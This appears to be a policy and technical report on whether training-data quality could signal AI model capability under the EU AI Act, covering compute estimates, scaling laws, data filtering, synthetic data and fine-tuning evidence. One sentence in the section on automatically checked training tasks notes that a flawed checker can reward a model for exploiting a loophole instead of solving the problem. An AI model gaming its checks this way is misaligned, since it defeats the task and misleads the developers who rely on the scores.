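# Training-data quality and type as regulatory indicators of AI model capability

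## What the law asks about training data, and the terms it uses

An AI model learns from training data, such as web pages, books, program code, images, protein sequences, and conversations that people wrote for the purpose. Developers of large models gather enormous amounts of it, and their choice of material affects what the model can do. Governments that want to give the most capable models extra scrutiny have mostly relied on the amount of computing used in training, because developers can estimate it in advance and outsiders can partly check it. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, uses this measure too, but it also lists the quality and size of the training data among the factors that the European Commission, the EU's executive, must consider when deciding whether a model belongs in the Act's category for the most powerful general models. The Act contains no method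 for judging the quality of the data.

### Tokens, parameters and compute

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Before training, software splits the text into tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. The model takes a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. The training program compares this prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts every parameter slightly to make that token more likely. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens (pre-training), then adjust the model on a much smaller set of chosen material, such as example answers to questions (fine-tuning, one form of post-training).

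Each token costs a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic. The prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out the adjustments takes about four more. This gives the usual estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

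Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's in-house research service, apply the same rule to Llama 3 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. A single training example of 1,000 tokens costs about 2.43 × 10^15 FLOP, and they put the whole of pre-training at about 3.8 × 10^25. Fine-tuning on example answers adds perhaps 3.5 × 10^23 by their own "educated guess", which is about 1%. So the fine-tuning data barely registers in the compute total, however much it does for the model. (The proportions are moving. The same study cites an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek spent around 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training.)

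The formula is rough. In the 23 cases that Erben and colleagues compared, estimates from parameters and estimates from hardware use differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. A more important limitation for this report is that the formula counts a token of spam the same as a token from a physics textbook.

### Size, quality and type

Suppose three students each read 1,000 pages before a chemistry exam. The first reads a clear textbook with worked problems, the second reads photocopied chemistry notes full of errors and repeated pages, and the third reads very good novels. Their "data" is equal in size. The textbook and the notes differ in quality, but the novels differ from both in type, and whether they are better or worse than the textbook depends on the exam.

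Data quality in AI means how much a given amount of data improves a model on stated tasks. A claim about quality therefore has to specify both the tasks and the model, since data that helps a weak model may do little for a more capable one. Data type means the data's subject, format or modality (text, images, sound or something else).

An indicator is something that can be measured before a model is tested, as evidence of what the model will be able to do. A threshold is a value of an indicator above which a rule applies. A capability evaluation is a test of what a trained model can do. Training compute is an indicator, and 10^25 FLOP is a threshold on it. Data quality could also serve as an indicator, but the AI Act sets no threshold for it.

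The Act also addresses data quality in its rules for "high-risk" systems, which can cause confusion. Providers of these systems, such as those that employers or police forces use for certain purposes, must meet standards for their data and how they manage it. Those standards concern whether a system is fit for a sensitive use, whereas an assessor classifying general models is concerned with whether good data has made a model unusually capable.

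### Two routes into the systemic-risk category

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. Every provider of such a model has basic duties, which include preparing technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training content. Providers of models in a narrower class, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, must also assess and reduce the risks those models could pose to society.

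Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model can enter that class in two ways. The first is by having "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have such capabilities unless the provider shows otherwise. The 70-billion-parameter model above used 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below this threshold. Llama 3 405B used almost four times the threshold.

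Article 52 gives a provider two weeks to notify the European Commission once a model meets the threshold, or once the provider knows that it will. The Commission explains in its FAQ on the Act that a provider can contest the classification with evidence that the model does not match the capabilities of the most advanced models. Safeguards the provider has added generally do not help its case, because they leave the model's underlying capabilities in place.

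According to the Commission's answers, a model's compute total includes the operations used to generate synthetic data (training data that a model or program produces) if the data is not publicly accessible, but it need not include the compute used to train the model that generated the data. Suppose a 405-billion-parameter model generated one trillion of the 15 trillion tokens in the earlier example, and those tokens are not publicly accessible. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this adds roughly 8 × 10^23 FLOP and brings the total to 7.1 × 10^24. The 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the larger model is not counted. The new model would therefore remain below the threshold, even though it may have learned a good deal from a much larger one.

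The second route covers models below the line. The Commission can designate such a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, if it finds capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the first route. In doing so, it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which include data quality. The EU AI Act's *Recital 111*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, describes the decision as "an overall assessment" of those criteria. Neither the recital nor the annex assigns them weights, so good data alone would not decide a case, and an assessor has no formula for weighing it against, say, a small number of users.

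Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object that equivalence with the most advanced models is a shifting standard. As newer models appear, an older one can drop out of the category even though its risks and uses have not changed. They also read Article 51 as requiring more than capability, because the Act separately defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant effect on the Union market and can spread along the chain of products built on the model. If they are right, a finding that excellent data has lifted a model to the frontier would be necessary for a capability-based designation, but the Commission would still have to show the risk.

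### What points (b) and (d) cover

Annex XIII has seven criteria:

| Point | Criterion |
|---|---|
| (a) | Number of parameters |
| (b) | Quality or size of the data set |
| (c) | Training compute |
| (d) | Input and output modalities, and specific types of inputs and outputs |
| (e) | Benchmarks and evaluations of capability, including autonomy and access to tools |
| (f) | Reach in the internal market, presumed high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU |
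| (g) | Number of registered end-users |

The full wording of point (b) is "the quality or size of the data set, for example measured through tokens". The only measure it names, the number of tokens, captures size but not quality. Two data sets of 15 trillion tokens get the same result even if one consists of carefully filtered textbooks and the other of scraped advertising. The Commission can still consider quality by itself, because the text says "quality or size", and it can use other measures, because tokens are only an example.

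The size half of point (b) also adds very little to points (a) and (c). An assessor who has the parameter count from (a) and the compute from (c) can calculate the number of training tokens by dividing the compute by six times the parameter count. For example, 6.3 × 10^24 divided by 6 × 70 billion gives 15 trillion tokens. The calculation is wrong for models that use only part of their parameters on each token, and it overstates the size of the data set when a developer runs through the same data several times. Still, for most purposes a regulator with (a) and (c) already knows roughly how much data there was, so quality is the part of point (b) that could add new information.

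*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, favours compute over data as a proxy because "data quality, not volume, is what drives model risk or performance". This is a reason not to count tokens, but it seems a weak reason to ignore data altogether, since the submission accepts that quality matters and objects only that compute is easier to track.

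Point (d) covers data type indirectly. It concerns the specific types of input and output the finished model handles, such as biological sequences, which include the strings of letters that stand for proteins or DNA. A model that handles protein sequences well was almost certainly trained on many of them, so an assessor can infer something about its training data. This inference works only for some kinds of data. A model trained on many chemistry papers takes in and produces ordinary text, so its input and output types do not reveal the chemistry. An assessor who cares about subject matter would have to consider it under "quality" in point (b), by arguing that the data is of high quality for chemistry tasks. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, addressed training data directly by setting a separate compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

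Purely biological models face a further obstacle. The Commission can designate a model only if it is a general-purpose model. Under the indicative test in the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a general-purpose model is one that was trained using more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. ESM3 is a family of models that design proteins and take no human language as input. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that the language condition excludes ESM3, even though Annex XIII names the kind of data it works with.

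The smallest version may also fail the compute condition. Qureshi and colleagues place it above 10^23 FLOP, but the 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens they report for it imply only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP.

They want the Commission to read "generality" more broadly, so that a wide range of tasks within biology would be enough, and then to designate ESM3 under the second route. The guidelines leave some room for this because they are not binding and call for case-by-case assessment, and the Commission says a model below the indicative test can still qualify if it is general enough. On the narrower reading, point (d) would have a smaller role, applying to a general language model that can also process protein or DNA sequences.

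### The expert studies of October 2025

On 14 October 2025 the Commission's in-house research service, the Joint Research Centre, announced six studies by outside experts on how to apply this part of the Act. They cover training compute, the definition of a general-purpose model, modified models, high-impact capabilities, safety benchmarks, and reach. None is devoted to data quality, although criteria (c), (e), (f) and (g) of the annex each have a study. The studies express their authors' views and do not bind the Commission, but they were the main scientific groundwork for these rules.

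The proposals mostly avoid using training data as a measure. For high-impact capabilities, Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025) combine scores on existing tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming into one weighted measure and compare it with a reference model that the regulator chooses. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, would decide whether a model is general-purpose by testing it in four areas of cognition, such as quantitative and logical reasoning. They quote recital 98, under which a model with at least a billion parameters and "a large amount of data" should count as general, so the Act's other reference to training data in this context also concerns its amount. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, count the people who use a model directly,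 because they are concerned about models that need not be especially capable spreading bias across millions of users.

In the compute study, Erben and colleagues cite data quality as a reason why compute is an imperfect guide. They list higher-quality data first among the ways developers reach a given level of capability with less compute, ahead of better architectures and new training methods. Their most concrete example is GSM8K, a test of school mathematics on which a score of 80% used to require a model of about 34 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on high-quality synthetic data raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score from 45% to 68%, using about 2% as much compute as its original training, and a 125-million-parameter model reached 63%.

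Neither small model reached 80%, and Erben and colleagues add that small models seem to lack the flexibility to reason across different domains. That caveat matters a lot under a law about general-purpose models, because good data on one kind of task can produce a strong score on that task while the model remains well short of the frontier overall.

They also suggest that regulators investigate any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute, mainly to catch providers who under-report. But better data would also make a model perform unusually well for its compute, even if the provider reported honestly, so a regulator would have to examine the data to tell which explanation was right. They also recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, to select the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer study. This would leave more models below the threshold, and those could enter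 the category only through a capability assessment or a designation under Annex XIII.

### No confirmed designation by December 2026

As of 4 December 2026, there was no confirmed case of the Commission designating a model under Annex XIII, and no known method for judging data quality under point (b). The first finding is firmer. Qureshi and colleagues note that the Commission would have to publish a designation, whereas a technical note on method could more easily be missed.

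Some events of 2026 can be mistaken for designations under the AI Act. On 31 August the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms. The designation was based on ChatGPT's more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, as The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) explained, and not on its training data or capabilities.

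The Commission has started enforcing the AI Act's own rules for general-purpose models, using powers it has held since 2 August 2026. By 11 October it was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies about their safety and security measures, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Arab 48 also noted that a request for information does not establish a breach. Euronews published *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) three days later. Neither development is a decision about how to classify a model.

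The lack of designations may mean that the compute presumption already covers the models that worry the Commission most. Point (b) still has no precedent, and the first assessor to rely on it will have to show that better data gave a model abilities well beyond what would be expected from its compute.

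## What data quality changes when the amount is fixed

To show that better data made a model unusually capable, an assessor needs an estimate of how much data quality affects capability. Researchers have a fairly good formula for how capability improves with more data, and most attempts to measure quality start by adding a term to that formula.

### A quality factor in the scaling law

A training program scores a language model by its loss, which is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. Loss falls along a smooth curve as models and data sets grow. The most widely used description of that curve, called a scaling law, comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who published it in 2022 along with a model named Chinchilla:

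loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Researchers estimate the other five values by training many models and fitting the curve to their losses. E is the loss that remains however large the model is, because a sentence can continue in many ways. A/N^α is the extra loss from a model too small to represent all the patterns in the text, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having seen too little text. The exponents α and β determine how quickly these two terms shrink as N and D grow.

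*Scaling Laws Revisited* (Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman, 2025) reproduces one set of values from 2022: E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. For the earlier example of 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, these values give a size term of about 0.083, a data term of about 0.084 and a loss of about 1.86.

This formula, like the compute formula, treats all tokens alike. The simplest way to add quality is to multiply D by a factor q, which is 1 for some reference data set. If q is 2, each token has the same effect as two reference tokens. The data term becomes B/(qD)^β, so doubling q cuts it by about 18% (2^−0.28 ≈ 0.82). In the example, the data term drops from 0.084 to 0.069 and the total loss from 1.857 to 1.843. The total loss falls by less than 1%, but most of it is the floor, which no developer can reduce. The part above the floor falls by about 9%.

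Because regulators count compute, a more useful measure is the compute multiplier, which is how many times as much compute a developer with only the reference data would have needed to get the same result. In the formula, q and D appear only as a product, so doubling q has the same effect as doubling the tokens. Compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so doubling the tokens at a fixed model size doubles the compute, and the multiplier is 2. It is also 2 if both developers choose the best balance of parameters and tokens for their budgets, since better data then acts like a budget q times as large. The example model used 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. With q = 2, it would perform like a model that used 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP on reference data, which is above the AI Act's threshold.

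An efficiency multiplier means little, though, unless the comparison data is specified. A dataset can easily be twice as efficient as raw web text, but it would be remarkable for one to be twice as efficient as the data that leading developers use.

### Whether one factor can describe a data set

Subramanyam and colleagues tested a scaling law with a data-quality term by deliberately corrupting training data. They trained 63 small language models on 0.1, 1 or 10 billion tokens of web text, and replaced half the tokens with random ones in anywhere from none to half of the samples. Loss rose smoothly as the share of corrupted samples increased, and the law fitted the results well.

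They include quality in the law as a separate power, Q^γ, where Q is the share of undamaged samples, and take their estimate of γ (about 0.40) as a sign that models tolerate moderate damage. This seems too generous, because their estimate of β is also about 0.40, so converting the damage into equivalent clean tokens gives a q almost equal to Q. The model learned about as much from ten billion tokens with half the samples damaged as from five billion clean ones, so the damaged samples contributed almost nothing even though half of each was intact. In a parallel experiment on translation, the same conversion gives a q of about 0.62 when half the samples are damaged, so those models did learn something from the damaged samples.

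Real web pages don't differ the way clean and randomly scrambled text do, and each of the two experiments used only one model size. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, come closer to what developers do. They made 23 data sets from the same web crawl by filtering it, removing duplicates or having a language model rewrite it, and trained over 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters.

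Their results weaken the case for a single factor. Changing the data changed the fitted law's exponents as well as its coefficients. If β differs between two data sets, the rate at which one set's tokens can replace the other's depends on the number of tokens. The curves for different data sets also crossed, so the data set that was better at a small scale could be worse at a large one. At the compute used for Llama 3 405B, the best ratio of tokens to parameters differed between data sets by a factor of up to 182. An assessor can still use q as a summary, but a developer who reports a multiplier of 3 should also have to state the compute and the tests for which it was measured.

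### Experiments that change only the data

The cleanest way to isolate the effect of data quality is to fix the model, the training program and the number of tokens, and change only the documents. DataComp-LM (Li et al., 2024) did this as a contest in which entrants selected documents from a pool of 240 trillion tokens drawn from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The organisers' own selection, DCLM-Baseline, contains about 3.8 trillion tokens from documents that a simple classifier chose because they resembled clear explanations and answers. FineWeb-Edu, also released in 2024, kept only pages that another classifier rated as educational. Training on those pages raised a small model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, from 33% to 37%.

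*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study by researchers at Apple, is more informative because it covers many scales. Its method, BETR, takes practice questions from standard tests and keeps the web documents that most resemble them. These are the results for models with 7 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens:

| How the documents were selected | Average of ten tests (%) | MMLU, one of the ten (%) |
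|---|---|---|
| No filter | 63.3 | 54.6 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 | 63.1 |
| BETR, aimed at 39 other tests | 65.0 | 63.1 |
| BETR, aimed at the ten tests | 66.5 | 62.6 |

All four models used about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. They would look identical under points (a) and (c) of Annex XIII, and under the token count in point (b), yet their MMLU scores differ by up to 8.5 points.

The Apple researchers also trained over 500 models with less compute and calculated compute multipliers from the fitted curves. BETR's multiplier was 4.7 compared with no filtering and between 1.8 and 2.8 compared with the strongest existing filters. The multiplier over no filtering varied a lot by task. It was 10.4 on a test of elementary science questions, but only 1.8 on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a word in a sentence refers to.

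Some of the gain comes from tailoring the data to the tests. On the 39 other tests, the model whose data was aimed at the original ten averaged 44.2%, below the 46.3% for DCLM-Baseline. Those ten tests cover science, general knowledge and common sense, so even a fairly broad set of benchmarks can overstate how much a model has gained from its data.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth of training compute for the most compute-intensive models at about 5 times a year. A multiplier of 4.7 therefore equals about a year of that growth. But every serious developer already filters its data, so the difference between two competent developers is probably closer to the lower range of 1.8 to 2.8, or below it.

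Over several years, the gains could add up to much more. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research institute Epoch AI, suggests that better data may account for most of the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability. It also warns that estimates of that fall are very uncertain. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) makes the same case for better data, drawing on experience in the field, where few changes to model design had comparable effects.

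*Pretraining progress is mostly data* takes a more direct approach, combining each year's published model recipe with each year's public data set, for 2019 to 2025. The design is good, but the largest runs used only 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the AI Act's threshold. By contrast, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its extrapolated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to the switch to the transformer (the design behind current language models) and Chinchilla's rebalancing of model size and tokens. Neither change involves data quality, and the gains from both grow with compute. The two findings cover different years and very different scales, so both could be roughly right, but neither gives an assessor a reliable figure for data's share at the frontier.

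### Duplicates and repeated passes

The same licence, press release or product page can appear on thousands of websites. Each copy adds to the token count, but the model learns little from copies after the first few. Ardalani and colleagues report that removing exact duplicates cut their data to 83% of its original size and reduced the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of 100. Removing near-duplicates as well raised the factor to 300.

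These factors look much too large to take at face value. They come from fitted curves extended far beyond the experiments, whose largest possible run (8 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens) would have used about 1/4,000 of the compute of Llama 3 405B. The fits also put the floor E at 0.50 before deduplication and 0.05 after exact deduplication, even though E is supposed to reflect the unpredictability of the test text, which was the same in both cases. With floors this far apart, the projected savings can become almost arbitrarily large. Deduplication could still quite plausibly save more compute than the reduction in size would suggest, since a heavily duplicated crawl covers a narrow range of text for its number of tokens.

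Developers also repeat data on purpose, by training on a whole data set several times. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) proposed a formula for what the repeats are worth. If U is the number of unique tokens and R the number of passes after the first, then

effective tokens = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

where R* is a constant that they estimated at about 15. With one trillion unique tokens, four passes are worth about 3.7 trillion fresh tokens, 16 passes about 10.6 trillion, and no number of passes is worth more than about 16.4 trillion. The first few repeats are almost as good as new data.

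Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that, under this formula, the benefit of repetition can level off but repetition can never do harm. In practice, a model that sees the same text too often starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting new text. This is called overfitting, and it happens sooner in large models. The researchers trained hundreds of models with up to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 passes over the data. They propose a simple correction that counts repeated tokens in full in the data term but adds a penalty of P × R × N/U to the loss, where P is a fitted constant.

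They then used each law to choose a model for the same budget of 2 × 10^19 FLOP and 500 million unique tokens. The Chinchilla law, which ignores repetition, gave a 700-million-parameter model and ten passes over the data. The 2023 formula gave 950 million parameters and seven passes, and the most detailed version of the new law gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The third model was best at predicting new text and did best on a set of language tasks. The harm from repetition also depends on training settings. Stronger weight decay, which keeps parameters close to zero, reduced the penalty by about 70%.

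For general web text this penalty is probably small. Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens by making about four passes over the 3.8 trillion tokens of DCLM-Baseline. By the 2023 formula, this is equivalent to training on about 14 trillion fresh tokens. The 7% loss from repetition is much smaller than the gain from filtering. N/U for a 70-billion-parameter model would be about 0.02, compared with 1.4 for the smallest of the three models above. The penalty matters much more when a large model makes many passes over a small specialist collection, such as laboratory protocols.

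### How the best filter changes with the budget

A stricter filter leaves better documents but fewer of them. The Apple researchers tested this trade-off by keeping the top 3%, 10%, 30% or all of a pool of web text. Keeping 3% worked best at 10^20 FLOP, 10% at around 10^22, and 30% at 10^23. They repeated no data, so larger models seem to benefit from variety itself, not just from avoiding a shortage of text.

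Their formula for the best percentage of the pool to keep is 4 × 10^−5 × C^0.25, where C is the compute in FLOP. If it held at larger scales, developers would do best to keep 99% of the pool at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the compute of Llama 3 405B. That is an extrapolation of more than two orders of magnitude, and the researchers doubt that the formula holds as it nears 100%. They also found that the best filter loosens much more slowly when model size is fixed and only the number of training tokens grows, which is closer to how developers build commercial models. The pool, Nemotron-CC, had already been deduplicated and partly rewritten, so keeping all of it would still mean using curated data.

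*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared standard filters with raw Common Crawl text. In a sample of about 670 million tokens, the raw text was the worst choice at low compute and the best at high compute, provided the model had at least 330 million parameters. Large enough models even improved when the researchers added documents with their words in random order, presumably because the models could still learn which words occur together.

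Good filtering still makes a model more capable at today's compute budgets. DCLM-Baseline's rules kept only 2.1% of that sample, about 14 million tokens, so the filtered models trained on the same small amount of text many times. As the samples grew, raw text needed more passes to catch up. For a 1-billion-parameter model, it needed about one pass over 670 million tokens, three over 2 billion and ten over 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues project that with all 240 trillion tokens, raw text would overtake a standard filter near 10^30 FLOP, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current pre-training runs. However, the advantage a developer measures in small experiments is likely to overstate how much the same filter improves its largest model.

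### Textbooks written by a model

*Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar et al., 2023) popularized the idea that a small amount of excellent data can replace a large amount of ordinary data. It described phi-1, a Microsoft programming model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on about 7 billion tokens. Most of the data was code that a classifier had selected for its teaching value, and the rest, under a billion tokens, was textbook passages and exercises written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Phi-1 solved about 51% of the problems in HumanEval, a test in which a model completes short Python functions. StarCoder, an open model with 15.5 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, solved about 34%.

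Critics suspected contamination, meaning that test problems or close copies of them had got into the training data. The suspicion was reasonable, because phi-1 scored 29% before it was trained on the exercises, and the exercises had the same format as the test. Gunasekar and colleagues anticipated this by deleting every exercise that resembled a HumanEval problem, more than 40% of the total, and training again. The new model still beat StarCoder. But Microsoft never released the data, so outsiders could not repeat the check. A team at Scale AI has since written new problems in the style of GSM8K, the school mathematics test, and found that Microsoft's later phi models were among those that did consistently worse on the new problems than on the published ones.

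Phi-1's data was probably much more efficient for teaching a model to write short Python functions, but by less than its HumanEval score suggests. The result is weak evidence about general ability. Ardalani and colleagues included textbook-style rewriting among their 23 data sets and report that mixtures of synthetic and natural text consistently did better than either alone, though the best ratio changed with compute. So the textbook approach seems to work better as a supplement to ordinary text than as a replacement.

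GPT-3.5 was also a much larger model than phi-1, so part of what phi-1 learned depended on the large amount of compute someone else had used to train GPT-3.5. Distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher", also relies on compute used to train another model. In one form, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token, which carry more information than the text alone. Epoch AI, in a joint article with policy researchers at Google DeepMind, gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. Generating synthetic data can also take a lot of compute. For phi-4, a later Microsoft model, it made up about a quarter of the pre-training compute.

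The most informative fact about the quality of distilled or synthetic data is often which model produced it. Two sets of a billion synthetic tokens on the same subject can differ greatly in quality if a frontier model produced one and a weak model produced the other.

### A thousand examples

In early 2025 several teams reported large gains from very small fine-tuning sets. For s1, Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 1,000 selected questions, mostly in mathematics, with worked solutions from a Google reasoning model. The model's score on AIME 2024, a 30-problem mathematics contest for strong school students, rose from 8 correct answers to 17 (about 57%), helped by a technique that makes it reason for longer before answering. For LIMO, Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model on 817 examples and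 also reached about 57%.

If each of s1's 1,000 examples had 5,000 tokens and the model went through them five times, it would train on 25 million tokens, which would take about 5 × 10^18 FLOP. Pre-training a model of this size on 18 trillion tokens, the amount Alibaba reports for the Qwen2.5 family, takes about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 700,000 times as much.

The s1 paper also varied quality directly. Before the longer reasoning was added, a model trained on the chosen 1,000 examples answered 15 of 30 problems correctly, compared with 11 for a random 1,000 from the same pool and 16 for the entire pool of 59,000. A difference of four on so few problems could easily be luck, but the results fit the idea that selection provided most of the gain that would otherwise have required more data.

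One objection is that the base model had already learned mathematics in pre-training, and the thousand examples only got it to write out long chains of reasoning and check its work. Much of the evidence supports this. Ye and colleagues' own hypothesis requires that pre-training has already supplied the relevant knowledge. When they trained an older Qwen model of similar size on the same examples, it scored only around 10% on AIME. Since the examples were the same, most of the difference in scores must have come from the base models.

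The objection is harder to apply to the distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek fine-tuned several Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples generated by its much larger R1 model. The distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, while DeepSeek got only 47% by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model of that size. Yue and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods by giving models many attempts at each problem. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved no problems that their base models couldn't also solve with enough attempts, but distilled models solved new ones. So larger sets of examples from a strong teacher probably add abilities, while sets of a thousand examples mostly bring out abilities the model already has.

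The distinction has a limited effect on classification, because the Act focuses on what the finished model can do, but it does affect where an assessor should look. A small, excellent fine-tuning set is much more of a warning sign when the base model is strong than when it is weak.

### Training on tasks with automatic checks

In reinforcement learning, the data set can consist of tasks without worked solutions, provided a program can check the answers. The developer might collect mathematics problems with known answers or programming tasks with tests. The model attempts each task several times, the checker marks the attempts, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the successful ones more likely.

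The gains can be large. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek's R1-Zero went from 10% to 71% on AIME 2024 in 8,000 steps of this training, which used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training the base model. OpenAI's o1, at its high-effort setting, scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. GPT-4o, which Epoch AI believes o1 was built on, scored 48%. Epoch AI guesses that the extra training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Part of o1's improvement came from letting it reason for longer when answering.

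The data used in such training is hard to measure in tokens. Suppose a developer has 50,000 problems of 100 tokens each, and the model makes 16 attempts at each problem, averaging 10,000 tokens per attempt. The problems total 5 million tokens, which is one three-millionth of a 15-trillion-token pre-training set. The attempts total 8 billion tokens, but the model generated those itself, and their number mostly reflects how much compute the developer chose to use.

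Neither number is a good measure of quality. A model learns little from problems it never solves, because there is no success to reinforce, or from problems it always solves, because there is nothing to correct. A flawed checker can also reward the model for exploiting a loophole instead of solving the problem. Developers have also started to use models to generate the tasks. For its Kimi K2 model, the Chinese company Moonshot AI used models to write whole practice environments, including the tools, the tasks and the rules for marking them. To judge data like this, an assessor would have to look at how difficult and varied the tasks are for the model in question, and at how reliably the checker marks them.

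## Scoring data quality, and why no score is standard

Developers score data constantly, because they have to decide which of many billions of web pages to train on. An assessor applying point (b) could use any of their measures. Some take little compute and use only the text itself, while the most informative one requires training models on the data. But developers designed these measures to choose data for their own models, which is easier than deciding whether another company's data is unusually good.

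### Rules and duplicate rates

For the simplest measures, a program counts a surface feature of a document's text and compares the count with a cut-off. This needs no AI model and runs on ordinary processors, so an assessor could check a very large sample at almost no cost.

FineWeb, the 15-trillion-token collection behind FineWeb-Edu, is an example of how such cut-offs are chosen. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) calculated more than 50 statistics for a better and a worse batch of web pages and turned the clearest differences into 16 candidate rules. They then trained models on text filtered by these rules and kept the three that helped most. These remove a document if at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together they removed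 about 22% of the tokens and raised the average test score by about 1%.

A cut-off like 12% is therefore known to work only for English web pages on those tests. Other rules fail badly outside their original setting. C4, an older web data set, dropped every page containing a curly bracket. That removes stray web code from prose, but it also removes most programs written in C, Java or JavaScript. Mohri and colleagues tested a standard rule that keeps a document only if it contains common English words such as "the" and "with" at least twice. Documents containing about half the tokens in raw Common Crawl failed the rule, and a physics textbook in German would probably fail it too.

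A duplicate rate is the share of documents that repeat others. Finding exact copies is easy, but for near-copies the assessor has to choose how similar two documents must be to count, and how widely to search. The FineWeb team found that the scope of the search matters a lot. When they removed near-duplicates across all their crawls at once, only 10% of one older crawl survived, and it was worse training data than the 90% they had deleted, with more advertising and more incoherent keyword lists. This is presumably because good pages reappear in many crawls while a lot of junk is unique. An assessor who treated a low duplicate rate as a sign of quality would have rated the surviving 10% above the better text that was deleted.

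### Perplexity

A reference model can also score a document by how well it predicts the text:

perplexity = e^(average loss per token)

An average loss of 3 gives a perplexity of about 20, which means the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Developers usually treat high perplexity as a sign of garbled text.

The reference model can be very simple. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how RedPajama-V2 sorts web pages using a model, trained on Wikipedia, that predicts each word from the previous four. This takes little enough compute to run on a whole crawl. A neural reference model with a billion parameters would need about 2 × 10^19 FLOP to score a sample of 10 billion tokens, which is still a small amount of compute for a regulator.

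Perplexity measures how predictable a text is for one particular model. A model trained on Wikipedia scores dialogue, dialect and program code poorly, however useful they are. A neural model takes in much longer stretches of text, so it can give an excellent score to a page that repeats one notice fifty times, because each copy makes the next easy to predict. It also gives low perplexity to documents from its own training data. Two assessors with different reference models could therefore rank the same corpora differently.

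### Classifiers trained to recognise good text

Most developers of large English data sets now use a trained classifier, and the two best-known public ones work quite differently.

For DataComp-LM, Li and colleagues trained a small, fast classifier on 200,000 examples labelled good and 200,000 random web pages labelled bad. Half the good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of synthetic instructions and answers for AI assistants. The others were posts from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, each joined to its top-rated answer. The classifier uses words and pairs of adjacent words to estimate the probability that a document belongs with the good examples. The developers then keep the top-scoring documents, such as the top 10%. A 10% cut-off keeps a tenth of any pool, however good or bad the pool is, so an assessor can't infer the absolute quality of the data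 from the fact that it passed.

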